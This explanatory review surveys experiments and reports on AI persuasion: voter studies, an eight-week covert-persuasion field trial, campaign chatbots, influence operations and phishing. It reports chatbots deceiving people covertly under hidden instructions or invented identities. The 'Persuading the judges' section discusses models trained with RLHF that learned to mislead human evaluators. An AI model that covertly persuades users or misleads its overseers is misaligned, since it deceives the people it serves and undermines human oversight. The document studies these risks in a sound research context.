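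Knowing something about the subject helps people resist arguments for wrong answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had American psychology students answer 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics and probability, and discuss some of them with GPT-4.5. In the first two experiments, the last question they discussed was one the student had been very unsure about, and the model was no more persuasive when it argued for the right answer than for the wrong one. On the first question they discussed, where students had been highly confident, it changed their minds 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. Students who were confident and right presumably had better reasons for their answers than those who were confident and wrong. Jones and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance, but it fits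 the earlier quiz experiment, in which Claude also persuaded many people to choose wrong answers about facts they did not know well.

A 57% success rate against confident, correct students is still high. In the third experiment, the researchers tested whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. The assistant was either right about four questions in a row or wrong about all four, then argued for the wrong answer to a question the student had got right with about 95% confidence.

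| | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answers | 67% persuaded | 21% persuaded |
| Students did not learn them | 38% persuaded | 48% persuaded |

When students weren't shown the answers, the difference between the two assistants was not statistically significant, so constant errors did not detectably make the model less persuasive. When they were shown the answers, students became much warier of the assistant that had misled them. But they also became easy to mislead for the assistant that had earned their trust, which then talked two-thirds of them out of a correct belief. Feedback helps people judge an adviser, but it can't protect them from one that is honest at first and misleads them only when it matters.

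Audiences can also discount a persuader who is telling the truth. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), ChatGPT argued for the views of academic economists and was instructed not to fabricate evidence. It persuaded people less when they perceived it as politically biased.

### Persuasive explanations and better decisions

If people could tell good arguments from bad ones, an AI adviser that argued for its recommendations should help them decide, because they would follow it only when its reasons were sound. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues tested this with 320 people in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026). Participants judged from a short profile whether a student would pass a class, or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. They saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right roughly 70%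 of the time, either alone or with an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

None of the explanations made a significant difference to accuracy. People followed the model more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none, but the increase was at least as large when the prediction was wrong as when it was right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an explanation makes people follow correct predictions 3 percentage points more often and incorrect ones 7 points more often. If 70% of predictions are correct, the change in accuracy is

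0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 7 = 0.

The extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down and seem to have convinced them less than the neutral ones did. They contained exaggerated and manipulative language, so a subtler style might have worked better. With 80 people for each style, the experiment could have missed a small gain. Still, the model was arguing for predictions it had actually made, and its explanations did not help people notice when those predictions were wrong.

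### Audience, evidence and developer

Some of the persuasive advantage of true claims comes from listeners, mainly when they already know the subject, soon learn the right answer or have a reputation to protect. People usually ask a chatbot about things they don't know, and may never find out whether a medical or financial decision was the best one, so this protection against false claims is weakest where bad advice could do the most harm.

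The evidence matters too, but only when a persuader has to stick to it. The instruction to be accurate reduced the effect of the case for conspiracy theories by more than half, but had little or no effect on the case against them. If both positions had equally good evidence, the instruction should have weakened them about equally. A model that is free to invent evidence can make up for a weaker case without the listener noticing.

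Most of the advantage therefore depends on whoever trains and instructs the model. Developers can build a strong preference for accuracy into a capable system, as GPT-5.2 shows, but the other three models suggest that they often haven't. Such a preference favours the truth only as far as the model's knowledge is correct. The 2024 study provides limited evidence on this. About 26 participants (1.2%) named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra mind-control experiments. GPT-4 Turbo had the same instruction to talk them out of it, but their belief did not fall, and the effect differed from that for other theories by about 21 points. The result is tentative because the group was so small, and it concerns a settled matter of record, which is the easiest kind of case for a model to get right. Where the evidence is incomplete, an accuracy rule would stop a model inventing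 documents, but could also make it argue more persuasively for a mistaken consensus than for a dissenter who turns out to be right.

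## How long the effects last and whether they appear outside experiments

Most of the experiments described so far measured opinions within minutes of a conversation that the researchers had arranged. An argument, true or false, changes little if people return to their earlier opinions within weeks or never hear it.

### After weeks and months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted everyone who had taken part in their experiments against expert persuaders. Of the people who had discussed British policies, 2,782 (about 69%) rated the same positions again, five to ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not clearly different from zero.

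The AI therefore kept about a seventh of its effect. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that this remainder is unlikely to come from participants telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since few people would keep that up for most of a year. Dropouts are also unlikely to explain the AI's remaining lead, because people returned at similar rates whether they had talked to an AI or a human. However, the researchers had not preregistered the follow-up.

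About four and a half months after the charity experiment, its participants received a new £1 bonus and again chose how much to give to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision, and the gap between them had shrunk from 14.7 percentage points to 1.4 (interval −2.2 to 5.0). The charity still had the money from the first round, though, and a short-lived effect is enough for a persuader who wants a single donation or a vote the next morning.

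Other researchers have followed people for shorter periods. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) recruited 5,198 Americans for an experiment on support for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower, in-state tuition fees at state colleges. A conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised support by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and 0.21 points of that increase (57%) remained five weeks later. A three-minute video of a teacher making the same case had almost exactly the same effect at both times.

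If the effect kept fading at that rate, less than 1% of it would remain after ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues found far more than that. The two studies used different models and subjects, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that much of the effect is lost in the first weeks and the rest fades slowly. The subject probably also matters. The conspiracy believers in the 2024 experiments had hardly moved back toward their earlier views after two months, perhaps because people encounter fewer new arguments for a particular conspiracy theory than for the other side of a tax debate.

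### Voters in three countries

Many voters have firmer views about presidential candidates than about policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could sway voters during the campaigns for the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian federal and Polish presidential elections. Each participant had a short conversation with a chatbot that promoted one of the two leading candidates. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

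AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes an experiment with more than 2,300 Americans two months before the 2024 presidential election. The model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues found shifts of about 10 points among voters who favoured the other side. Americans may have been harder to move because they had already heard so much about both candidates.

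PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that about a third of the initial shift persisted when the researchers contacted participants again weeks later. For the likely Trump voters, a third would be a little over one point. The article also reports that a version of the chatbots that could not use facts and evidence lost more than half its persuasive power. This fits the explanation that models persuade mainly through the information they supply.

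*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) notes that these effects are several times larger than those of typical political adverts. That comparison uses results from separate experiments. Chen and colleagues compared the two directly in their second experiment, in which 5,267 Americans either watched a real campaign advert of 30 to 60 seconds or talked to Claude 3.7 Sonnet about immigration, transgender people's use of public toilets or the minimum wage. The chatbot was no more persuasive than the adverts, whose effect was slightly larger, by 0.06 points on the five-point scale.

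The chatbot in Chen and colleagues' experiment wrote a median of 281 words per conversation, much less than the AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, which averaged slightly more than that in a single reply. Chen and colleagues' participants also had to watch the adverts, which viewers at home can ignore.

### By telephone

All these chatbots communicated through text. *The sound of persuasion* describes an experiment in which 4,300 people spoke by phone with a lifelike AI agent that tried to change their view on a political topic. Every agent had the same prompt, but the researchers randomly gave it a male or female voice. This let them separate the effect of the voice from the effect of what men and women tend to say.

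*Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Век, describes AI phone calls lasting two to three minutes about either defence spending or aid to the poor. GPT-4o wrote the replies, and one of 14 synthetic voices spoke them. On average, people moved towards the side the AI argued, and they moved further on defence than on aid. Whether the voice was male or female made no significant difference.

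The result matters because speech removes much of a model's advantage in producing words quickly. At an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, a three-minute call has room for some 450 words from both parties together. An AI can evidently still shift opinions within that limit, though the experiment had no human callers for comparison. It is also weak evidence about unsolicited calls, because the participants had agreed to take part and knew beforehand that they would talk to an AI.

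### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

In every experiment so far in this section, the researchers made sure the persuasive conversation took place. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, posted November 2026) tested what happens when the conversation has to arise on its own.

The researchers built a chatbot service with the usual features, including web search, voice input and a phone app. It ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2, with Claude Sonnet 5 as an option. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who could import a file of preferences from the AI they already used. Participants spent the first four weeks getting used to the service, and the researchers paid them to use it for tasks such as planning a trip. Their trust in it rose slightly.

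The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. Over the next eight weeks, they paid every participant $4 for each week in which that person held at least ten conversations, on any subjects they chose.

In the covert group (1,422 people), the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. When a conversation turned to a subject such as jobs, taxes or automation, the assistant was to add one or two sentences for or against the policy, but only if they fitted naturally and at most once per conversation. The control group (1,106 people) used the same assistant without the instruction. The overt group (632 people) did too, but at the final survey they had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

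Velez and colleagues chose basic income as the policy to give covert persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, politicians of both parties have backed similar ideas, and it relates to everyday worries about money and work.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (95% interval 0.00 to 0.07), or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The overt conversation moved it about ten times as much, by 0.36 standard deviations (interval 0.31 to 0.41). The researchers also estimated the effects on a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, counting only people who supported it as voting yes. Covert persuasion would have changed the vote by 1 percentage point, which could be chance (interval −1.6 to 3.7), and the overt conversation by 21 points. Seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks showed no detectable effect and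 no sign that one was building up.

Timing explains part of the tenfold gap. People in the overt group answered minutes after their conversation, whereas a covert mention of basic income might have come weeks before the survey. If the overt effect had faded to a third, as in the election experiments, it would have been 0.12 standard deviations, still three or four times the covert effect. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks later to measure how long each effect lasted, but they dropped it because the covert effect was so small.

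### Low exposure or weak argument

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the argument at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to each user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the covert group had had at least one conversation in which basic income came up. The researchers estimate that reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks without these additions.

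The covert group held 92,308 conversations, about 65 per person. Basic income came up in roughly 3.4% of them, or about two conversations per person in eight weeks. Subjects such as immigration and abortion would have offered even fewer opportunities. Immigration accounted for 0.3% of conversations on the service and abortion for 0.04%, compared with 1.8% for economic problems and 4.5% for everyday money and work.

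Low exposure can't explain the whole gap, however. The instruction raised the share of people whose assistant argued its assigned side at least once by 51 percentage points. If it had no effect on anyone else, the average effect on the people it reached was

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

With perfect exposure, the covert effect would therefore have doubled, but only to about a fifth of the overt effect. The table shows these figures with two others from the same project.

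| Situation | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| One overt conversation about basic income | 0.36 |
| A conversation about social media with a model told to favour it | 0.17 |
| Covert argument, people reached who had an opening in the last day | 0.14 |
| Covert argument, everyone reached | 0.07 |
| Covert argument, whole group | 0.03 |

The social media figure comes from a test in the third week, before the main experiment began. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For half of them, the assistant had an instruction much like the later covert one, and for the others it gave a balanced account. So a similar instruction could persuade people when the conversation was certain to be about social media. Three weeks later, 60% of that effect remained.

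The third row suggests that recent mentions had more influence than old ones. It covers people who, within 24 hours of the final survey, had a conversation where the subject could come up. When the researchers widened the window to seven days, the figure fell from 0.14 to 0.09. These groups depend on what people chose to talk about, so they may differ in other ways. Velez and colleagues warn against reading the results as causal.

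The covert conversations also contained little of the argument. The sentences naming basic income came to a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt conversation. Participants in the covert group who saw the argument at all saw it in about 3.7 conversations on average, or roughly 200 words in total. This estimate combines an average with a median, but it suggests that many people in the covert group read about as much on the subject as the overt group did. They read it in short pieces, weeks apart, while trying to do something else, and had little reason to reply.

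The experiment offers only weak evidence that more exposure would not have strengthened the covert effect. The researchers replayed people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the assistant the most openings. The top third went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations each and the bottom third 0.78, yet the covert effect was no larger in the top third. If the effect grew in proportion to the number of conversations, its expected size would be about 0.05 standard deviations in the top third and 0.02 in the bottom third, a difference the experiment was too small to detect.

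Both explanations therefore hold. Low exposure halved the effect, and most of the remaining gap exists because the arguments were brief, incidental and often old by the time of the survey.

A company could instruct its chatbot to argue harder, but users noticed even this restrained version. The covert group was more inclined than the control group to say that the service felt biased and was trying to persuade them, by about 0.12 standard deviations on each question. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that covert persuasion has a commercial cost. Their evidence is people's stated intentions, as the covert group trusted the service as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages.

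### What one policy and eight weeks leave open

The effects may differ on other issues, and it is hard to guess whether they would be larger or smaller. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election, where people hold firmer views. The payments and suggested topics also gave the model more chances to persuade than ordinary use would. But other methods could produce larger effects, because the researchers used only a hidden instruction. They did not change the sources the model searched or train it to persuade, and such training produced the largest gains in the 2025 study of British politics.

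Participants also knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive content, which could have made them more wary. Four weeks is a short time to learn to trust an assistant. Someone who has relied on the same chatbot for years may take its passing remarks more seriously, or may have learned to skim them.

The experiment also tested only one policy at a time. A company that wanted to move its users to the political left or right could slant its answers slightly on a hundred subjects, giving it a chance to influence them in far more conversations. Velez and colleagues reply that outsiders would then also have a hundred subjects on which to detect the slant. No one knows whether small pushes on many related subjects add up to a change in someone's general outlook, and eight weeks may be too short to find out.

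The sample was more Democratic and more politically engaged than the electorate. It may also have been harder to persuade than the paid survey takers in most experiments. Before the launch, the researchers tested one overt conversation about basic income on 1,000 Prolific users. DeepSeek moved them by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude by 0.82, compared with 0.36 for the overt group in the field experiment. The tests were not identical, but the difference suggests that results from such panels may overstate the effect on other people.

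### Reach, effect and retention

A persuader's total influence is roughly a product:

people reached × effect on each × share of the effect retained.

A large effect on each person can't make up for a very small number in the first place. Chen and colleagues discovered how small that number can be when they advertised a political chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered $1 to anyone who talked to it. The advert appeared to 8,253 people, of whom 73 held a conversation of at least two messages, or 0.88%. In their first experiment, a conversation raised support for lower tuition fees by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points, or 38% of that, remained a month later. Showing the advert to a million people would then gain

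1,000,000 × 0.88% × 13% × 38% ≈ 440 supporters.

The video of the teacher had the same effect in the experiment, but YouTube can make people sit through a video before the one they want. They will pay less attention than participants told to watch carefully, so suppose that only 1% of the effect survives. Showing the video to a million people would gain

1,000,000 × 1% × 13% × 38% ≈ 490 supporters.

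The video does slightly better, even though each conversation is a hundred times as persuasive as each viewing.

Chen and colleagues' best-known finding is that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, while conventional advertising costs $100. The chatbot's apparent price advantage depends on their very pessimistic assumption that advertising would keep only 1% of its experimental effect on YouTube. They had asked 12 experts for estimates and used the lowest. At the median estimate of 14%, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. They also assumed that the chatbot would keep its full effect outside the experiment, although the people they recruited through Meta were less willing to engage with it than the paid participants were.

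Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that making a persuasive argument is the easy part. A persuader first has to get someone's attention and then, harder still, change a view the person already holds. He expects these obstacles to limit good uses as much as bad ones. For example, a chatbot that can talk people out of conspiracy theories still has to get believers to talk to it.

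Tadepalli adds that experiments remove most of the difficulties of real persuasion. Participants have agreed to give their attention to a long exchange, which suggests to him that they don't hold their views very strongly, and they trust the AI by default. A canvasser on a doorstep has none of these advantages. Tadepalli also argues that if AI were winning over voters, signs of it should have appeared by now, and he finds none in the 2026 midterm elections, in campaigns' use of chatbots to text voters or in foreign influence operations.

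Recruitment for the eight-week experiment supports the point about attention. Velez and colleagues invited 4.97 million voters, offering a free assistant and weekly payments, and only 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand.

### Replies to the argument from exposure

The argument is strongest for campaigns and others who have to find their own audience, whereas a company that runs a popular chatbot already has one. The 1-point effect in the covert group already accounts for people who never received the chatbot's argument, so among a million users it would mean 10,000 changed votes, more than 20 times as many as the advertised chatbot would gain. The estimate is so uncertain that the true number could be zero, and the policy was easy to argue about. Still, a tiny effect on every user can change more votes than a large effect on the few people who answer an advert, and the company pays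 nothing extra to reach its users.

Chatbots' political reach may also grow as people use them more. According to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite, 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting. At that rate, someone who had 65 conversations in eight weeks, the average in the covert group, would have about a 28% chance of discussing an election at least once. Three or four times as many conversations would make it likely. Velez and colleagues expect the people who raise politics to be the most engaged and so the hardest to persuade. That seems right for most of them, but less so for the 0.01% of conversations in which people ask how to vote, because those users are inviting advice and some have presumably not decided.

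Velez and colleagues accept that an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election. The effect would not need to last long if the persuasion took place in the last few days before the vote. However, Velez and colleagues expect covert persuasion to have less effect in a prominent election than it had on the issue of basic income.

An effect that size would also be very hard to detect. The margin of error on the ballot question was about ±2.7 points, and detecting a 1-point effect reliably would have required nearly 30,000 people in the final survey instead of 2,566. Election results are an even less precise measure. Tadepalli points out that Republicans paid for about 90% of the spending on AI-generated adverts in the midterms, and that polls in key races then underestimated the Democrats by about four points, the opposite of what effective AI persuasion would produce.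 This is reasonable evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a small one, because a four-point error could easily hide a one-point gain, and a generated advert is very different from a conversation. If both parties used equally persuasive chatbots, many voters could also change their minds without changing the result.

Experiments may understate how persuasive models can be. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, compares two measurements of GPT-4o on r/ChangeMyView. Contractors hired by OpenAI rated its arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones, while the accounts in the covert Zurich experiment reportedly changed minds at a rate in the 98th percentile. The gap is weak evidence about the model by itself, because the first figure is based on raters' judgments of the arguments and the second on how often posters awarded a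 delta for changing their view. The Zurich system also chose each comment from 16 drafts and posted under a false identity. But the gap suggests that unscrupulous people will get more out of a model than most researchers can.

Linch nevertheless gives more weight to the lack of visible influence, and places current AI somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion, broadly defined to include building relationships and capturing attention. By that definition, a model that beats champion debaters in an arranged conversation can still be a mediocre persuader.

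## Misuse, risks to public knowledge and safeguards

A model that argues well but has no easy way to reach people is most useful to someone who already has an audience. American campaigns could reach voters in 2026 through lists of their phone numbers. Russian and Iranian operators reached people by getting stories into media outlets that already had readers.

### Campaigns that text back

Ace Parsi, a Democrat who ran for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia, called himself "personally pretty against AI" and drafted a proposal to block data centres that local people don't want. His campaign still used chatbots to text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) explains that a campaign using such a system gives a language model approved material and instructions on how to engage people. The model can then hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters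 care about and, in some cases, try to change their minds.

Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, reported that a person usually writes and sends the first text, and the model takes over when somebody replies. One vendor, Convos, had about 50 campaigns as clients by July 2026, up from 10 the year before. According to Deseret News (2026), its models learn entirely from material such as the candidate's website, past remarks and favourite talking points.

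Another vendor, Vector Political, told Javaid that it had sent 2.5 million texts that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. That is close to the 0.88% of people who talked to the chatbot that Chen and colleagues advertised on Meta's platforms. If each conversation gained as much lasting support as theirs did, 25,000 of them would produce

25,000 × 13% × 38% ≈ 1,200 supporters,

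divided among all the firm's clients. The real figure may well be lower, since many people who answer a campaign's text probably support the candidate already. But a few dozen votes can decide a local race.

Some people in the industry doubt that AI can make political texting effective again. Jessica Alter, who chairs a group that helps Democrats with digital marketing, told Javaid that it used to work until campaigns overused it. One voter in Cleveland was getting up to five messages a day and said she had no idea who was sending them.

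### Where advocacy becomes deception

A text is not deceptive merely because a machine wrote it. If a voter asks about police reform and a campaign's chatbot correctly explains the candidate's position, that is ordinary advocacy, and the chatbot may be more accurate than a tired volunteer. The campaign deceives voters when it deliberately gives them a false belief, whether about the policy or about who is writing.

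North Dakota and California require campaigns to disclose in the first message that the voter is talking to a virtual assistant, and New Jersey may soon require them to disclose when they use AI to provide election information. Josh Justice, who runs a platform for texting between people, told Javaid that a disclaimer makes AI texting much better but "defeats the purpose". If he is right, part of the value of these texts comes from voters thinking that a person made the effort to write to them.

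A chatbot that writes in the candidate's own voice is harder to classify. It might promise a voter that the candidate will oppose a new fuel tax that she supports, perhaps without anyone intending to deceive. Human volunteers also make promises they shouldn't, but a chatbot can repeat the same false promise in thousands of conversations before anyone notices. Nathan Rifkin, whose company organises and raises money for progressive campaigns, gave the risk of false information as one reason to avoid the technology.

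An accurate message can still deceive readers about its source. If a correct article about a war appears under the name of an invented journalist, readers will misjudge what it may have left out, because they don't know who chose the facts.

### The operations OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two campaigns of this kind, one Russian and one Iranian. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a third six weeks earlier. The last column of the table gives OpenAI's rating of each campaign's impact on a scale from 1 to 6.

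| Operation | What ChatGPT contributed | What people did | How far it spread | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Burke Institute (Russia) | Promotional posts, replies to other users and logos | Filled a website with copied research, some of it under the wrong names | Few views, though its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each | Low 3 |
| "Dark Clark" (Russia) | Internal reports, fake leaked documents and scripts for audio clips | Ran a think tank whose Latin American staff did not know who employed them | Fact-checks, official denials and a reaction from a member of the European Parliament | 5 |
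| "Bogus Bylines" (Iran) | Polished articles, pitches to editors and batches of comments | Posed as seven invented journalists | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | 4 |

Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that most campaigns OpenAI tracks score 1 or 2. OpenAI named the Dark Clark operation after Mia Clark, the invented head of the think tank. The operation mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, but it also took up local disputes. During anti-government protests in Bolivia in May, it released a fake recording of a water company employee claiming that the government was about to cut off La Paz's supply, which the government had to deny.

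The operators said they also impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked some schools into holding activities about Ukraine. The activities featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Polish outlet reported on one of the events, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning entry to people who profess support for Bandera.

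The ratings measure how far a story spread, and a story can spread widely without changing many minds. Neither the Bolivian denial nor the Polish politician's reaction shows how many people believed the original claim. The operators' own reports are also unreliable. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) notes that the operators took credit for events they had not caused.

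The Russian operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and AI-generated fakes were a small part of their workload. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that much of the think tank's published research was original work by its unwitting staff. OpenAI thought both campaigns closely resembled operations from before generative AI, with some steps made easier.

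ChatGPT probably mattered more to the Iranians. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that it gave them prose authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which a similar group would have struggled to write a few years ago. The operation published about 100 articles between July 2025 and October 2026, fewer than seven a month, which two human writers could manage, so volume was not the main benefit. It did use the model to produce bulk comments in English and Persian, but these attracted few likes, views or replies.

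The articles had a better chance of being read because the outlets already had readers. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, and the Middle East Monitor, a British site, published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors. Even so, Johnson reports that the articles often drew little reaction. According to LAist, OpenAI's investigator Ben Nimmo had said two years earlier that AI increases the volume of propaganda and improves its translation but doesn't solve the problem of distribution.

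These cases are a biased sample because they come from companies that look for misuse of their own models and publish some of what they find. An operator who runs an open model privately has no account that OpenAI could ban, so the most careful operations are probably missing. The missing operations could also be less effective, because successful campaigns tend to attract investigators.

### Fraud

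Criminals also use models to persuade people to hand over money. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an organised crime network, apparently in Cambodia, that tried to make its existing scams more efficient and free of errors. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to write more engaging messages that sounded less obviously foreign. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, includes scams and fraud among its seven areas of misuse. Such cases can't show how much the models help, because that would require a comparison with the same scam run without AI.

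In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested phishing emails written by AI and by humans on 101 volunteers. Phishing emails try to get people to click on a harmful link, and spear phishing tailors the email to its target. Ordinary phishing emails got 12% of recipients to click. Tailored emails from human experts got 54% to click, as did emails that an AI system researched and wrote without help.

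With roughly 25 people in each group, the margin of error on each figure is about 20 points, so the tie between AI and experts is very approximate. Their lead over ordinary phishing is much more certain. It includes the effect of tailoring, which seems to matter more here than in political argument, perhaps because an email about your own research project looks as if a colleague sent it. Clicking is only an early step towards a loss, and the experiment didn't measure how many people would have gone on to enter a password or send money. Criminals may benefit mainly from lower costs, since a program can research and write to thousands of people while an expert handles a few.

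### False experts and false agreement

An appeal to authority is useful evidence only if the expertise is real. The International Burke Institute claimed to have experts such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The institute had attributed one, about migration, to an Australian professor of food science. This apparent expertise lent credibility to a "sovereignty index" that praised Russia and criticised Western countries.

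False testimony is even harder to check than a claim to be a professor, because readers have no way to look up an anonymous person's memories. The Zurich researchers' software, for example, posted on Reddit as an invented trauma counsellor. Models let people produce such testimony with almost no effort, and if people respond by trusting all personal accounts less, real victims and patients will lose some of their influence.

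The best objection is that none of this needs AI. The Burke Institute's copied articles did not come from OpenAI's models, and some of its other articles seem to be machine translations of a Slavic writer's work. People have also faked credentials for centuries. But the Reddit bots could invent a life story to suit each discussion far faster than a human team could.

One operator can also use many accounts to make a view seem widely shared. Suppose a council asks residents about closing a library, and 30 of the 40 comments it receives come from one program. Councillors would reasonably conclude that most interested residents hold the view expressed in those 30, because comments from 40 separate people would be good evidence. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably run from China, that used invented American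 identities to enter debates about AI.

There is little evidence that faking public agreement with mass-produced content works well. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* found that operations relying on mass-produced, provocative content drew minimal engagement. Hackenburg and colleagues' study of British politics also found no persuasive advantage in appeals to what other people think, though one chatbot's claim that most people agree is weaker evidence of consensus than dozens of people who seem to agree independently.

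Badouard (2026), in *« IA, dis-moi pour qui voter »*, summarises a tradition in media sociology going back to Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld in the 1950s, which holds that people mostly align their opinions with those of their own social group, and that the media influence them indirectly, through the members who follow the news and discuss it. On this view, a thousand fake accounts could have less influence than one respected neighbour. Campaigns could still use AI to reach voters through people they know, and Schneier on Security's *AI and Voter Engagement* suggests that some candidates may use it for "relational organizing", in which supporters talk to their own contacts.

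### More claims than anyone can check

The AI persuaders in the 2026 experiments made about 37 fact-checkable claims in a conversation of roughly 14 minutes. If a person needs ten minutes to check each one, checking them all takes

37 × 10 = 370 minutes,

or more than six hours. Few people would do this for a view on rail fares. The same imbalance affects newspapers and public consultations, where an official may have to answer every factual claim in every letter.

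Machines can also check claims, as Hackenburg and colleagues' automated fact-checker did fairly reliably. Such a checker is a strong safeguard if people use and trust it. It works less well on invented personal experience, which can't be looked up, or on a set of true claims that omits the most important one. Readers also have to trust the company that runs the checker, and that company could become very influential.

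### Who controls the persuader

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that contests now settled partly by skill and motivation could come to depend on access to the most powerful AI. A lobbying firm with the best model might beat a rival with a stronger case. Their results make this plausible, since 48% of participants who initially opposed a position ended up supporting it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. But each participant heard only one persuader, so the experiments didn't test what happens when both sides have a model.

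Persuasive models may also be too cheap for anyone to monopolise. Hackenburg and colleagues made a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, so two campaigns with unequal budgets could have fairly similar models. Reach would be a larger advantage, and the owner of a popular chatbot has more of it than anyone else.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* is the best evidence against expecting AI persuasion to change political views much. Badouard suggests that chatbots might be more influential than older media because they seem human and can keep up a personalised exchange for a long time. He imagines French voters waking up on 18 April 2027, the day of the presidential election's first round, and asking a chatbot whom to vote for, given everything they have told it over the past months.

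### Persuading the judges

Developers and regulators rely on people to decide whether a model is safe or its answer is correct. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that a model with goals its developers did not intend could influence these judgments. Their experiments did not test this possibility, but there is some evidence for it from ordinary training.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, makes its wrong answers harder to spot. They gave people a few minutes to judge whether each answer was right. After training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about a text and 18 on programming problems. The models had become better at making wrong answers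 look right but not at the tasks themselves, although nobody had told them to mislead.

Unlike these raters, professional auditors can take more time, run a program to see if it works, and compare a model's account of its actions with the actions themselves. But knowledge alone may not be enough protection. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. An auditor should therefore rely as much as possible on tests whose results the model's arguments can't affect, and record a provisional verdict before reading its explanation.

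### What cheap advocacy could improve

The features that make models useful to propagandists could also help people with little money. A tenants' association can't afford a lobbyist, but it can ask a model to turn its members' complaints into a submission with the relevant housing rules attached. Parsi's campaign faced a similar problem, and he said he used AI to make voters feel heard. Convos promises a reply within 30 seconds in any language, which could help voters whom volunteers can't talk to.

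Language models might also leave citizens better informed. They have talked people out of false conspiracy theories, and they can prepare people for false rumours in advance. In an experiment with 5,432 registered American voters just before the 2024 election, AI-generated explanations of why certain election rumours were false reduced confidence in those rumours, both immediately and in a follow-up later in November. A plain article did about as well as a chatbot, so the benefit came mostly from the information.

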